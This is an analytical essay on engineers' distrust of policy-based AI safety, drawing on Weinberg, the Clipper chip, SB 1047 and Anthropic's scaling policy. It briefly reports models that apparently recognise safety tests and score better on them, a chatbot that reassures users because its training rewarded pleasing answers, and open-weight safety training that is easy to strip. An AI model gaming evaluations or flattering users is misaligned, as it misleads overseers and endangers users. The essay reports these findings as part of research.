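# Why engineers distrust safety by policy, and what that costs AI alignment

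## The claim that safety is an engineering problem

Many engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that safety has to come from the design of the system, and that laws, treaties and company rules cannot supply it. Nuclear engineers and car-safety campaigners were already arguing over versions of this belief in the 1960s. It now influences what AI researchers work on, what their employers ask of governments, and whom people hold responsible when a system does harm.

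Medical advice from chatbots shows the disagreement clearly, because people are trying both approaches at once. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that tells people how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of the tool, which researchers at a New York medical school ran using 60 patient scenarios they had written. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It recommended an evaluation within a day or two for some patients whose breathing was about to fail.

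An engineer sees a fault to repair. The company collects the cases the model got wrong, has doctors write or grade better answers, trains the model on those answers, runs the test again and ships the new version. If the repair works, every user gets it at once, nobody has to change a habit, and no court or legislature has to act. But the next update may undo it, so the researchers want continued independent monitoring, DHInsights reports.

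A lawyer treats a harmful failure as a question of who should pay. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety, while OpenAI says that it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals. A judgment for Winters would not repair the model, but it would make leaving the model unrepaired more expensive for OpenAI and for any competitor that took the judgment into account. Lawsuits are slow and begin only after someone gets hurt, but they remain possible. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that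 courts have refused to extend to chatbots the protection of Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Technical safety means trying to make AI safe by changing the system itself, through training, testing, safeguards or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Policy-based safety means trying to make it safe by changing what people and organisations are allowed or required to do, through law, treaty, standards, licensing or binding company rules. A company rule that forbids laboratory staff to release a model before an outside test therefore counts as policy, even if no government is involved.

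Alignment is the part of technical safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A chatbot that misreads symptoms has made a medical mistake, but one that reassures a frightened man because its training rewarded pleasing answers has an alignment problem, which more medical knowledge would not fix. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts "technical alignment", which is fidelity to the operator's intentions, with a "sociotechnical alignment" that includes institutions, laws and public values. The narrow sense has the advantage that engineers can test for it.

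### Weinberg and the technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. He later defined it as a way of resolving a social problem by clever use of technology, "with little or no alteration of social behavior". *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) is the classic argument for such fixes. By social engineering he meant any attempt to get people to behave differently, usually through law, moral teaching, education or organisation.

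Weinberg argued that technological problems are easier to solve than social ones because far fewer people have to make decisions. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm the rest, so solving it means persuading or forcing all of them to give up some immediate advantage. Mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison, Weinberg thought, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Success is also easier to recognise with a technological problem. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) said that a hydrogen bomb either goes off or it doesn't, whereas nobody can say when a city is renewed enough.

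Weinberg took one of his examples, road deaths, from Ralph Nader, who was then campaigning against unsafe cars. Teaching millions of people to drive carefully is slow and may not work. A safer car protects careless and even drunk drivers without changing how they drive, and only a handful of manufacturers have to change what they do. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) quotes a letter in which Weinberg told Nader that he had first given the talk with "a bit of tongue-in-cheek". He said the logic of the car campaign had persuaded him that technology could replace more social engineering than he had suggested.

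The safer car is a less purely technical fix than Weinberg suggested. Somebody has to get manufacturers to build it, and a law helped do that in September 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Weinberg himself gives an example of policy alone making driving safer. *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) estimates that the 55 mile per hour speed limit, which the United States had adopted to save oil, had probably saved 10,000 lives a year. He disliked the limit because it took time from drivers.

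Weinberg conceded from the start, in 1966, that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His best example of both their power and their fragility was the peace that the hydrogen bomb had imposed. He granted his critics that implementing a fix takes social action, and that technology would "never replace social engineering". But he thought it could widen the social engineer's options and buy time.

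By 1978 Weinberg also had an arithmetical reason for caution. He took an estimate that a reactor of a common type had a 5 in 100,000 chance of melting down in any year. With 100 reactors, the expected rate is 100 × 0.00005 = 0.005 meltdowns a year, or one every two centuries, which he called acceptable. With 10,000 equally safe reactors, it is 0.5 a year, or one every two years, which he thought probably too high. He expected engineers to keep lowering the risk per reactor, but he no longer thought that would be enough. Because he thought safety needed both technology and social engineering, he proposed confining nuclear power to a few large permanent sites with a lasting professional staff, modeled on the people who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

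The same calculation applies to chatbots. Around 40 million US adults use OpenAI's tool for health advice each day, according to OpenAI figures that Digital Health cites. If one in 100,000 of them got a dangerous answer, that would be 400 people a day.

Of Weinberg's concessions, later critics focused most on the one he had given the least weight, that a fix may move a problem or hide it. Cases where a fix moved a problem are easier to document than cases where it hid one. Weinberg himself blamed the interstate highways for much of the decay of American cities, and he acknowledged that the green revolution, which raised crop yields in India, had put farm labourers out of work.

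It is harder to spot when a technical fix hides a problem, and the clearest case is one of Weinberg's own ideas. In August 1965, riots broke out in the Watts district of Los Angeles after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Johnston recounts that two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest air-conditioning slum dwellings, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. In a second letter he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He meant it to buy time for deeper changes. But if it had worked, the streets would have been quiet without any change in the policing, and the people with power to change the policing would have had less reason to do so. The philosopher Arne Naess made the general point in the 1970s that a fix looks reasonable largely because someone has already framed the problem narrowly.

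A good test result can also hide problems that a fix leaves unsolved. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger write that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died at far higher rates. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a score can rise because a model recognises the test. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can design safety into a model alone.

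None of this shows that fixes in general fail. Vaccines are a fix, and they work.

### Priority, sufficiency and rejection

An engineer who calls safety an engineering problem may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

Priority is the claim that technical work should come first. The reasoning is that a law requiring chatbots to recognise emergencies does little good until somebody knows how to build such a chatbot, or at least how to test for one. Priority does not follow from thinking that alignment is the central problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, thinks alignment is central, but in a passage that Großmann quotes, it puts a drastic policy first by calling for all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

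Two kinds of case would count against priority. One is a rule that reduced harm before any technique was ready, as the speed limit did without any new device in the car. The other is a technique that companies already had and left on the shelf until a rule made them use it. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson offer a way to judge in advance when research deserves the first call on money and attention. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the three conditions they proposed in 2008:

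- the technology itself embodies most of the chain of cause and effect between problem and solution;
- people can judge the result by criteria that few dispute;
- research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three conditions but, according to Sarewitz and Nelson, the teaching of reading does not. The problem of chatbots missing emergencies meets two of them fairly well, because doctors mostly agree on what an emergency is and methods for retraining a model exist. It does less well on cause and effect, since a patient who gets the right advice may still stay at home. Alignment also has training methods to improve on, but it does worse on agreed criteria because people disagree about whose intentions or values a system should follow. Where the conditions are not met, Sarewitz and Nelson still favour research, but as a long-term exploration with a good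 chance of failure, which is an argument against delaying other measures until it succeeds.

Few people assert sufficiency, the claim that technical work would be enough, outright. Safe Superintelligence comes closest. Fortune (2024) reported in June that Ilya Sutskever, until then chief scientist of OpenAI, had founded the company with two partners. It says it approaches safety and capabilities "as technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs", and its statement does not mention law. But it also promises that its business model will insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure, so even this company relies on its organisation and incentives as well as on engineering.

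A system that did what its designers intended and still caused serious harm would refute sufficiency. So would a known repair that nobody made because nobody had a reason to. Großmann gives a candidate for the first from work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing. Software sends patrols where the records show most crime. The patrols then record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send still more patrols. This feedback loop can grow out of control even if every officer records crime accurately. A defender of sufficiency can fairly answer that this is a design fault, and that a better design would correct for where the patrols went. But this kind of answer can easily make the claim untestable. If any bad outcome counts afterwards as something the designers did not really intend, then by definition no aligned system could ever cause harm. The test is fair only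 if someone writes down the intended behaviour beforehand.

Rejection is the claim that policy does more harm than good. Weinberg came close to it in 1976, when he replied to two sociologists, Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, who had called his approach insensitive to the structure of social problems. In the reply, which Johnston quotes, he argued that social fixes "have a history of going more awry" than technological ones because they go to the heart of the matter. He had a point, since a measure that reaches deep into how people live can do more damage when it is wrong. But his favourite example was Marxism, and the record of Marxism is very weak evidence on whether a government should license reactors or fine a chatbot company.

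Rules that reduce a harm with drawbacks most people accept would be evidence against rejecting safety by policy. A list of failed rules doesn't justify rejecting it, since anyone could also list failed engineering fixes. It is more useful to compare the same hazard with and without a rule, counting both the harm the rule prevented and the drawbacks it had. People can also reject some policies and accept others. Someone may think a particular AI law is harmful but have no objection to liability suits.

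People can accept some of these claims and reject others, though slogans obscure this. In a 1966 essay, Weinberg leaned towards priority but denied sufficiency. A person can believe in sufficiency and regard policy as merely redundant. It is also consistent, if bleak, to reject policy and doubt that engineers will succeed either.

### The three communities

Some people in US laboratories, Chinese laboratories and institutes, and the open-source community hold some version of these claims. These groups are useful to compare because they mostly build large language models, read much of the same research and use similar training methods. If they disagree about rules, the technology alone is unlikely to be the reason.

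US laboratories grew up with few binding rules on AI and wide freedom to write their own, while Chinese laboratories work under a state that regulates what their models may produce. Open-source developers publish models that anyone can run and change, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A rule that binds the original developer may not bind someone who modifies a copy, and the developer's safety engineering may not survive the changes. Großmann cites work by Dev and colleagues finding that safety training in open-weight models is relatively easy to remove. Comparing the three groups can suggest what drives the distrust of policy, but it can't isolate a single cause, because the groups differ in money, politics and language as well as in the rules they face, and they overlap, since several Chinese laboratories release open-weight models.

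## The reasons engineers give for distrusting rules

Most of the reasons AI engineers give for distrusting rules date back to at least the 1990s, when internet engineers and cryptographers used them in arguments about rules for network standards and wiretaps. Some are complaints about bad rules, and better drafting could answer them. Others, if true, would count against almost any rule, and those matter most to anyone who thinks policy does more harm than good.

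### Testing and running code

The engineers' best reason for distrusting rules is probably that laws are harder to test than designs, which would be true even if every official were honest and clever. An engineer can run the same test on two versions of a chatbot, keep the one that fails less often, and restore the old version the same day if the new one turns out worse. A legislature passes one version of a statute, usually for everybody at once, so nobody can see how the same country would have fared without it. When a statute achieves nothing, its supporters can always say that things would otherwise have been worse.

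But a test covers only what somebody thought to check. It took outside researchers to show how often OpenAI's health tool underrated emergencies. Statutes are also easier to test than the argument implies. Countries and states pass them at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without a rule, and a legislature can give a rule an expiry date. These comparisons are much rougher than a software test, but they measure what happens to people, which a benchmark score does not. The argument is therefore a reason to check and revise rules, but not to do without them.

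The preference for what works became a creed in July 1992, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, told the engineers, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." He had in mind a rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an official plan from the late 1970s. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes OSI as a comprehensive set of standards that would have left no room for the internet people now use.

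*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how IETF working groups are meant to make decisions without voting. The IETF has participants but no members, so it would be hard to say who had a vote. The chair of a working group asks whether there is any choice that someone cannot live with, and why. If the objection exposes a real defect, the group changes the design. If the group has considered the objection and answered it, the chair can go ahead even though the objector is still unhappy, and the objector can appeal. Sometimes the chair asks each side to hum, to gauge support without a count. Five people with a sound technical objection can therefore hold up a proposal that a hundred others support. Experience with working software matters more than an elegant design, so a group may prefer a clumsy protocol that resembles code already in use to a cleaner one that nobody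 has tried. Resnick concedes that in practice the engineers had drifted towards something very like voting.

No law requires manufacturers to follow the resulting standard. They follow it because non-compliant equipment won't connect to everyone else's, and customers notice at once. That is a real achievement of governance without a legislature, but it depends on manufacturers being hurt by their own non-compliance. A company that ships an insecure product may mostly harm other people, and the harm may come later. Russell (2014), in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, quotes a slide from the same talk on which Clark called security a critical problem and said that lack of it meant "the END OF LIFE AS WE KNOW IT". Many of the harms people fear from AI look more like the harms of insecure products than those of incompatible ones.

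The early internet engineers also had the backing of the US Defense Department. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes an email exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's argument that OSI's procedures were more open in one important sense, while the internet's designers had to satisfy only that one customer. Government funding was part of the reason they could do without kings. A technical standard is also a kind of policy, since it specifies what organisations should build. Clark objected to certain ways of making rules, not to rules in general.

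### The Clipper chip

The case against government rules that cryptographers remember best began in the early 1990s. Americans could then legally use any encryption within the US, but the law classed it as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recounts that AT&T announced a telephone accessory in 1992 that scrambled calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices.

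The government announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It offered strong encryption that companies could export freely, on condition that the government could decrypt the calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies would each hold part of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. The chip encrypted each call with a new key and sent a copy of that key, locked with its secret key, along with the encrypted speech. Police with a warrant could record the call, identify the chip, get both parts of its secret key from the agencies, and use them to unlock the call's key.

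Technical people objected almost immediately. They asked why criminals would use encryption that the government said it could read, how anyone would protect the database of keys, and why companies should buy special hardware when software could do the job. They also asked why anyone should trust a cipher the NSA had designed in secret.

Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him samples of a newer device built on the same scheme and agreed that he could publish his findings. He wanted to know what stopped a user from keeping the strong encryption while leaving out police access. The receiving chip was supposed to prevent this by working only if it received a valid packet of key information. Blaze found that the validity check was so weak that a cheat could produce a bogus packet that passed by trial and error. The cheat could then talk to any honest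 Clipper user without the police being able to recover the key.

The New York Times ran the story at the top of its front page in June 1994. But Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on a team the government had chosen to evaluate the system, told the paper, "I don't think this undermines the Clipper", according to a copy of the article posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list. NIST (1994), the agency that sets civilian computer standards, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that the private sector was free not to use it.

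Few chose to, and AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. Officials revived the idea under other names for several years, then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened the end but that Clipper would have failed anyway. The key database was too attractive a target, and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it nearly free. The disaster that the police had predicted did not happen. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the US government's report for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. That count may understate the problem a little, since police who expect encryption may not ask for a wiretap.

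Any rule that depends on a technical mechanism needs hostile outsiders to attack the mechanism before anyone relies on it, and secrecy prevents them from doing so. A law requiring AI developers to pass a safety test would have the same weakness if no outsider could examine the test.

Much of the rest applies only to Clipper. Buyers were expected to pay more for a product that served them less well, and they were free to refuse. Its purpose was also surveillance, whereas a rule requiring an outside safety test doesn't put a back door in anyone's telephone. Clipper was also a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because officials tried to settle a conflict between privacy and policing with a chip. People who cite the episode against policy are therefore also citing a failed piece of engineering. The police eventually adapted by changing how they investigated, and strong encryption spread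 into ordinary products after another policy decision, a change in the export rules.

### Pace, reach and expertise

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei writes that four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. A bill drafted at the start of such a period would describe technology that was obsolete by the time the bill took effect.

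Governments can act much faster than legislatures, though, when they already have the power. On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. The NSA also moved quickly with Clipper, which was still not a good scheme. The argument that law moves too slowly works best against statutes that specify a technique, because rules that specify a harm or a duty go out of date more slowly. The Florida lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on the ban on practising medicine without a licence, which is much older than chatbots, although nobody yet knows whether a court will apply it to one.

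Engineers also object that a rule constrains only people who obey it or can be made to. If careful companies obey and reckless ones move abroad or ignore the rule, it may leave a more reckless set of developers than before. Cryptographers raised a version of this objection when they asked why criminals would use Clipper. It was close to decisive there, because anyone who wanted privacy could get other software.

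Yet export law also affected encryption that it did not forbid. Strong encryption was legal inside the United States, but according to Blaze the threat of losing foreign sales was enough to discourage the industry from putting it in products at all. Rules can have this effect when a few companies supply everybody. Training the most capable AI models costs so much that few companies can do it, so a government can put pressure on those few. Open-weight models reduce that advantage, but they also weaken built-in safeguards, which can't protect people anyway if a developer decides not to install them.

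Engineers also doubt that officials understand what they are regulating. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter who works with computer vision responded to Amodei's essay by saying he or she feared that policymakers worried about chatbots would write rules for "AI" so broad that they also covered industrial cameras. That could easily happen, because the definition in an AI law decides who has to comply, and writing a good one takes technical knowledge.

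The NSA's staff knew as much about codes as almost anyone, yet they released the Clipper scheme with a weak check in it, so ignorance doesn't explain that failure. The expertise argument can also apply to engineers. Amodei's essay proposed faster drug approval, and a commenter who works in drug research replied that this was typical of technology executives who don't understand pharmaceutical science. Safety in medicine, policing or employment takes knowledge that AI engineers mostly lack. A government that lacks technical knowledge can hire experts or ask for advice, but many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them.

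### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. A large company can survive legal fees, audits and months of delay that would put a small one out of business, so it may gain from a strict rule despite the expense of complying. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, applied the idea to AI in Hardcore Software's *Regulatory Capture*. He argues that a well-placed company that begs for regulation is attempting capture, and that its advantage is knowing more about the technology than the regulator does.

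Unlike the others, this reason gets stronger when a company asks for rules. Amodei's essay called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance, and they came within hours. The mirror site Frontpage copied the Hacker News discussion when it was about two hours old, and the first comment accused the leading company of using state power to keep competitors out. Another commenter thought the aim was to make compliance unaffordable for open-source developers and "pull the ladder up behind us". Someone else read the essay's call for companies to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) as a plan to outlaw open-weight models.

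A few people in the discussion disagreed. One asked how testing could shut out start-ups if it applied only above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation used in training), since anyone who could pay for that much computation could presumably pay for an audit. This is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about a well-funded developer that wants to publish its weights, because the security rules might not permit publication, and money doesn't solve that. Another commenter said it was normal and healthy for interested parties to propose regulations, and that deliberation should be robust enough to cope with their proposals. The thread shows what hostile programmers say but not how common they are, because people choose whether to post and annoyed people post more.

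Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August. The headline includes the reply that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That doesn't fully answer the charge, because regulatory capture would also help incumbents thrive. Matthew Petti argued in Reason in September 2026 that would-be regulators, including leaders of the AI industry, were pushing to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the means to defend itself.

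Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is evidence against the idea that he invented them to protect a lead, but it is weaker than it first seems, because a company in second place also gains if nobody can start a third company.

The text of a rule is better evidence of whether it will be captured than Amodei's motives are, because a self-interested person can propose a good rule, and others can later capture a rule that was proposed sincerely. Capture is more likely if the rule exempts existing models, if the leading companies write the tests, or if the cost falls on newcomers regardless of how dangerous their models are. It is less likely if independent testers run the tests and the rule applies first to the companies that asked for it. A serious risk of capture is a reason to draft rules this way. It would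 justify rejecting policy altogether only if no draft could avoid capture, or if the captured rule would be worse than no rule.

### Money

Outsiders often have a simpler explanation, that engineers distrust rules because rules cost their employers money. Engineers' salaries and shares depend on shipping products, and people are good at finding principled reasons to support what pays them. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because a company can hire and promote people who already dislike regulation.

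Engineers' reactions should differ depending on whether money or principle drives their distrust, at least when a rule helps some employers and hurts others. If money drives it, engineers whose companies would gain from a rule should like it, and people who leave the industry should distrust rules less. If engineers distrust rules because they believe rules can't be tested or enforced, neither an employer's gain nor leaving the industry should make much difference. The Hacker News commenter worried about computer vision doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because he describes himself as deeply invested in the systems that a broad rule would burden.

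Blaze is a more useful example. AT&T was selling the Clipper telephone when he published his attack on the system inside it, so his employer had a financial interest in his keeping quiet. Some AT&T executives couldn't understand why he would publish, but the managers of Bell Laboratories backed him regardless of the effect on sales. One researcher in an unusually independent laboratory can't refute the money explanation, but his case shows that a technical objection can survive even when it goes against the employer's financial interest.

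The money explanation can also become impossible to refute. People can say that a company opposes rules to protect its profits or asks for them to capture the regulator, so greed accounts for either position. To test the explanation, someone would have to work out who stands to gain from a particular rule before asking anyone what they think of it.

### How engineers learn the attitude

Students have no employer to protect, so if they already hold the attitude, it must come from something else. Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, looked for part of the explanation in engineering schools. Her 2014 article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed 326 students at four US colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Of these, 55% attended MIT and the rest attended Olin, Smith or the University of Massachusetts. Cech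 asked them how important three things were to a successful career: ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, and the ways people use machines. She also asked how much they personally cared about things like improving society and helping people in need.

Cech found that the students' concern with public welfare fell during college and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. In an earlier analysis of 245 students from the same project, *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), Cech combined the three career questions into one five-point scale. The average dropped from 4.35 in the first year to 3.89 in the third. Most of the drop came from the question about understanding how people use machines, which fell from 4.28 to 3.55, while the one about professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. The measure of personal concern fell by 0.18 of a point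 over four years.

Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" in which engineers learn to treat social questions as irrelevant to real engineering, to rank technical skills above social ones, and to believe that success reflects talent and effort. Students who thought their programme stressed ethical and social issues reported more concern later. But in the 2010 analysis, the programme's emphasis and the student's school and sex together explained only about 4 to 6% of the variation in how much students changed.

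The study has no comparison group, such as history students, so the fall may reflect growing up or going to college rather than studying engineering. The first-year scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left more room to go down than up. The largest falls came on questions about what makes a career successful, and a student who rates ethics lower there may care about it as much as before but have learned what employers reward.

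Who stays in engineering may also matter. Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, tracked 122 students who entered engineering at one university in 2011. Of those with the strongest sense of social responsibility, 45% left engineering, compared with 28% of the others. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, and a group that entered in 2015 showed no such pattern after three semesters. Departures can't explain the falls that Cech measured in 2010, because that analysis covered only students who stayed. They could, however, make the profession less socially minded than its first-year classes. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, criticised Cech's sample as mostly white and wealthy, and planned to put her questions to students at five California State University campuses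 from autumn 2025.

Cech asked students how important their programmes considered the policy implications of engineering, which was the closest she came to asking what they thought of regulation. On a four-point scale, the average answer fell from 2.91 in the first year to 2.68 in the third, while the score for foundations in mathematics and science stayed above 3.7. That looks more like indifference than hostility. An engineer who has learned that rules are someone else's responsibility may not form an opinion about them until one gets in the way of her work.

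## US laboratories: from a technical programme to requests for rules

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and the company promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Three years later, both men signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down.

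### Superalignment

Companies align today's chatbots largely by having people judge the answers, which stops working once people can't tell whether an answer is right. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, test it thoroughly, and then run enough copies of it to work out how to align more capable systems.

In the team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did about as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, a model between the two, although it could have learned to copy its teacher's mistakes. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies align real products.

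Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got anything close to the promised computing power. The promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded what it bought later, so if the company's supply had grown tenfold, the team's share would have been 2%.

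The episode is poor evidence about the techniques, because nobody found out whether four years of well-funded work would have been enough. It is better evidence that technical safety depends on decisions about who gets the computers, and nobody outside OpenAI could make the company keep its word. OpenAI had not claimed that engineering would be sufficient, either. In its announcement, it said that superintelligence would require new institutions for governance as well as alignment. At most, OpenAI held the priority claim, and it did not act on that claim when the work needed resources.

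### SB 1047

California came close to making some safety promises enforceable in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they didn't.

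OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that rules on matters of national security should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away, and that Congress had failed to act. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing any federal safety rules to replace state ones. Leaving regulation to the federal government could therefore have meant having no rules at all, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere.

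Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the original developer of an open-weight model would be responsible for what other people did to it. An amendment shifted responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model. This only partly addressed her objection, because someone can remove a model's safeguards for far less.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. It wanted the state to let companies write their own safety plans and punish them if a bad plan led to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe precautions in advance. After Wiener accepted many of its requests, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Amodei later explained his mixed feelings about the bill by pointing to Anthropic's own rules. He wrote that with a rigid list of requirements, things that turn out to matter very little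 can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can correct such a list much more easily than a legislature can.

More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill, and some of them worked for companies that opposed it. This counts against the theory that engineers' opinions simply follow their employers' financial interests, though people who sign letters are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

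Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller models in risky settings could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He was still open to a law, and a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted federal rules, but it opposed the only strict bill that was close to passing.

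### The Responsible Scaling Policy

How much risk a private company may impose on everyone else is a political question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, replaced it with several questions that engineers could work on. Anthropic picked a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tested new models for it during training. If a model had the capability, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause training or delay the release until they were.

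A rule of this kind avoids several of the engineers' usual complaints, because people who understand the technology write it, it applies only when a test gives a reason, and the company can revise it quickly. According to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (2026), the policy also led the company to build better classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish frameworks.

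Testing turned out to be the weak point. Anthropic found the capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. But passing those tests didn't show that a model would much help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

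Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to stop, so Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model on its own whenever it lacks the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should have. Anthropic argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It gave the example of a security standard, drawn up by the research organisation RAND, that is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls this standard "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation. It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

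Anthropic has replaced the single ladder of requirements with one list of precautions that it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and another that it recommends to the whole industry. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that explains how dangerous its models are and what the company is doing about the danger. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review.

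Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while its competitors carried on. Time also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

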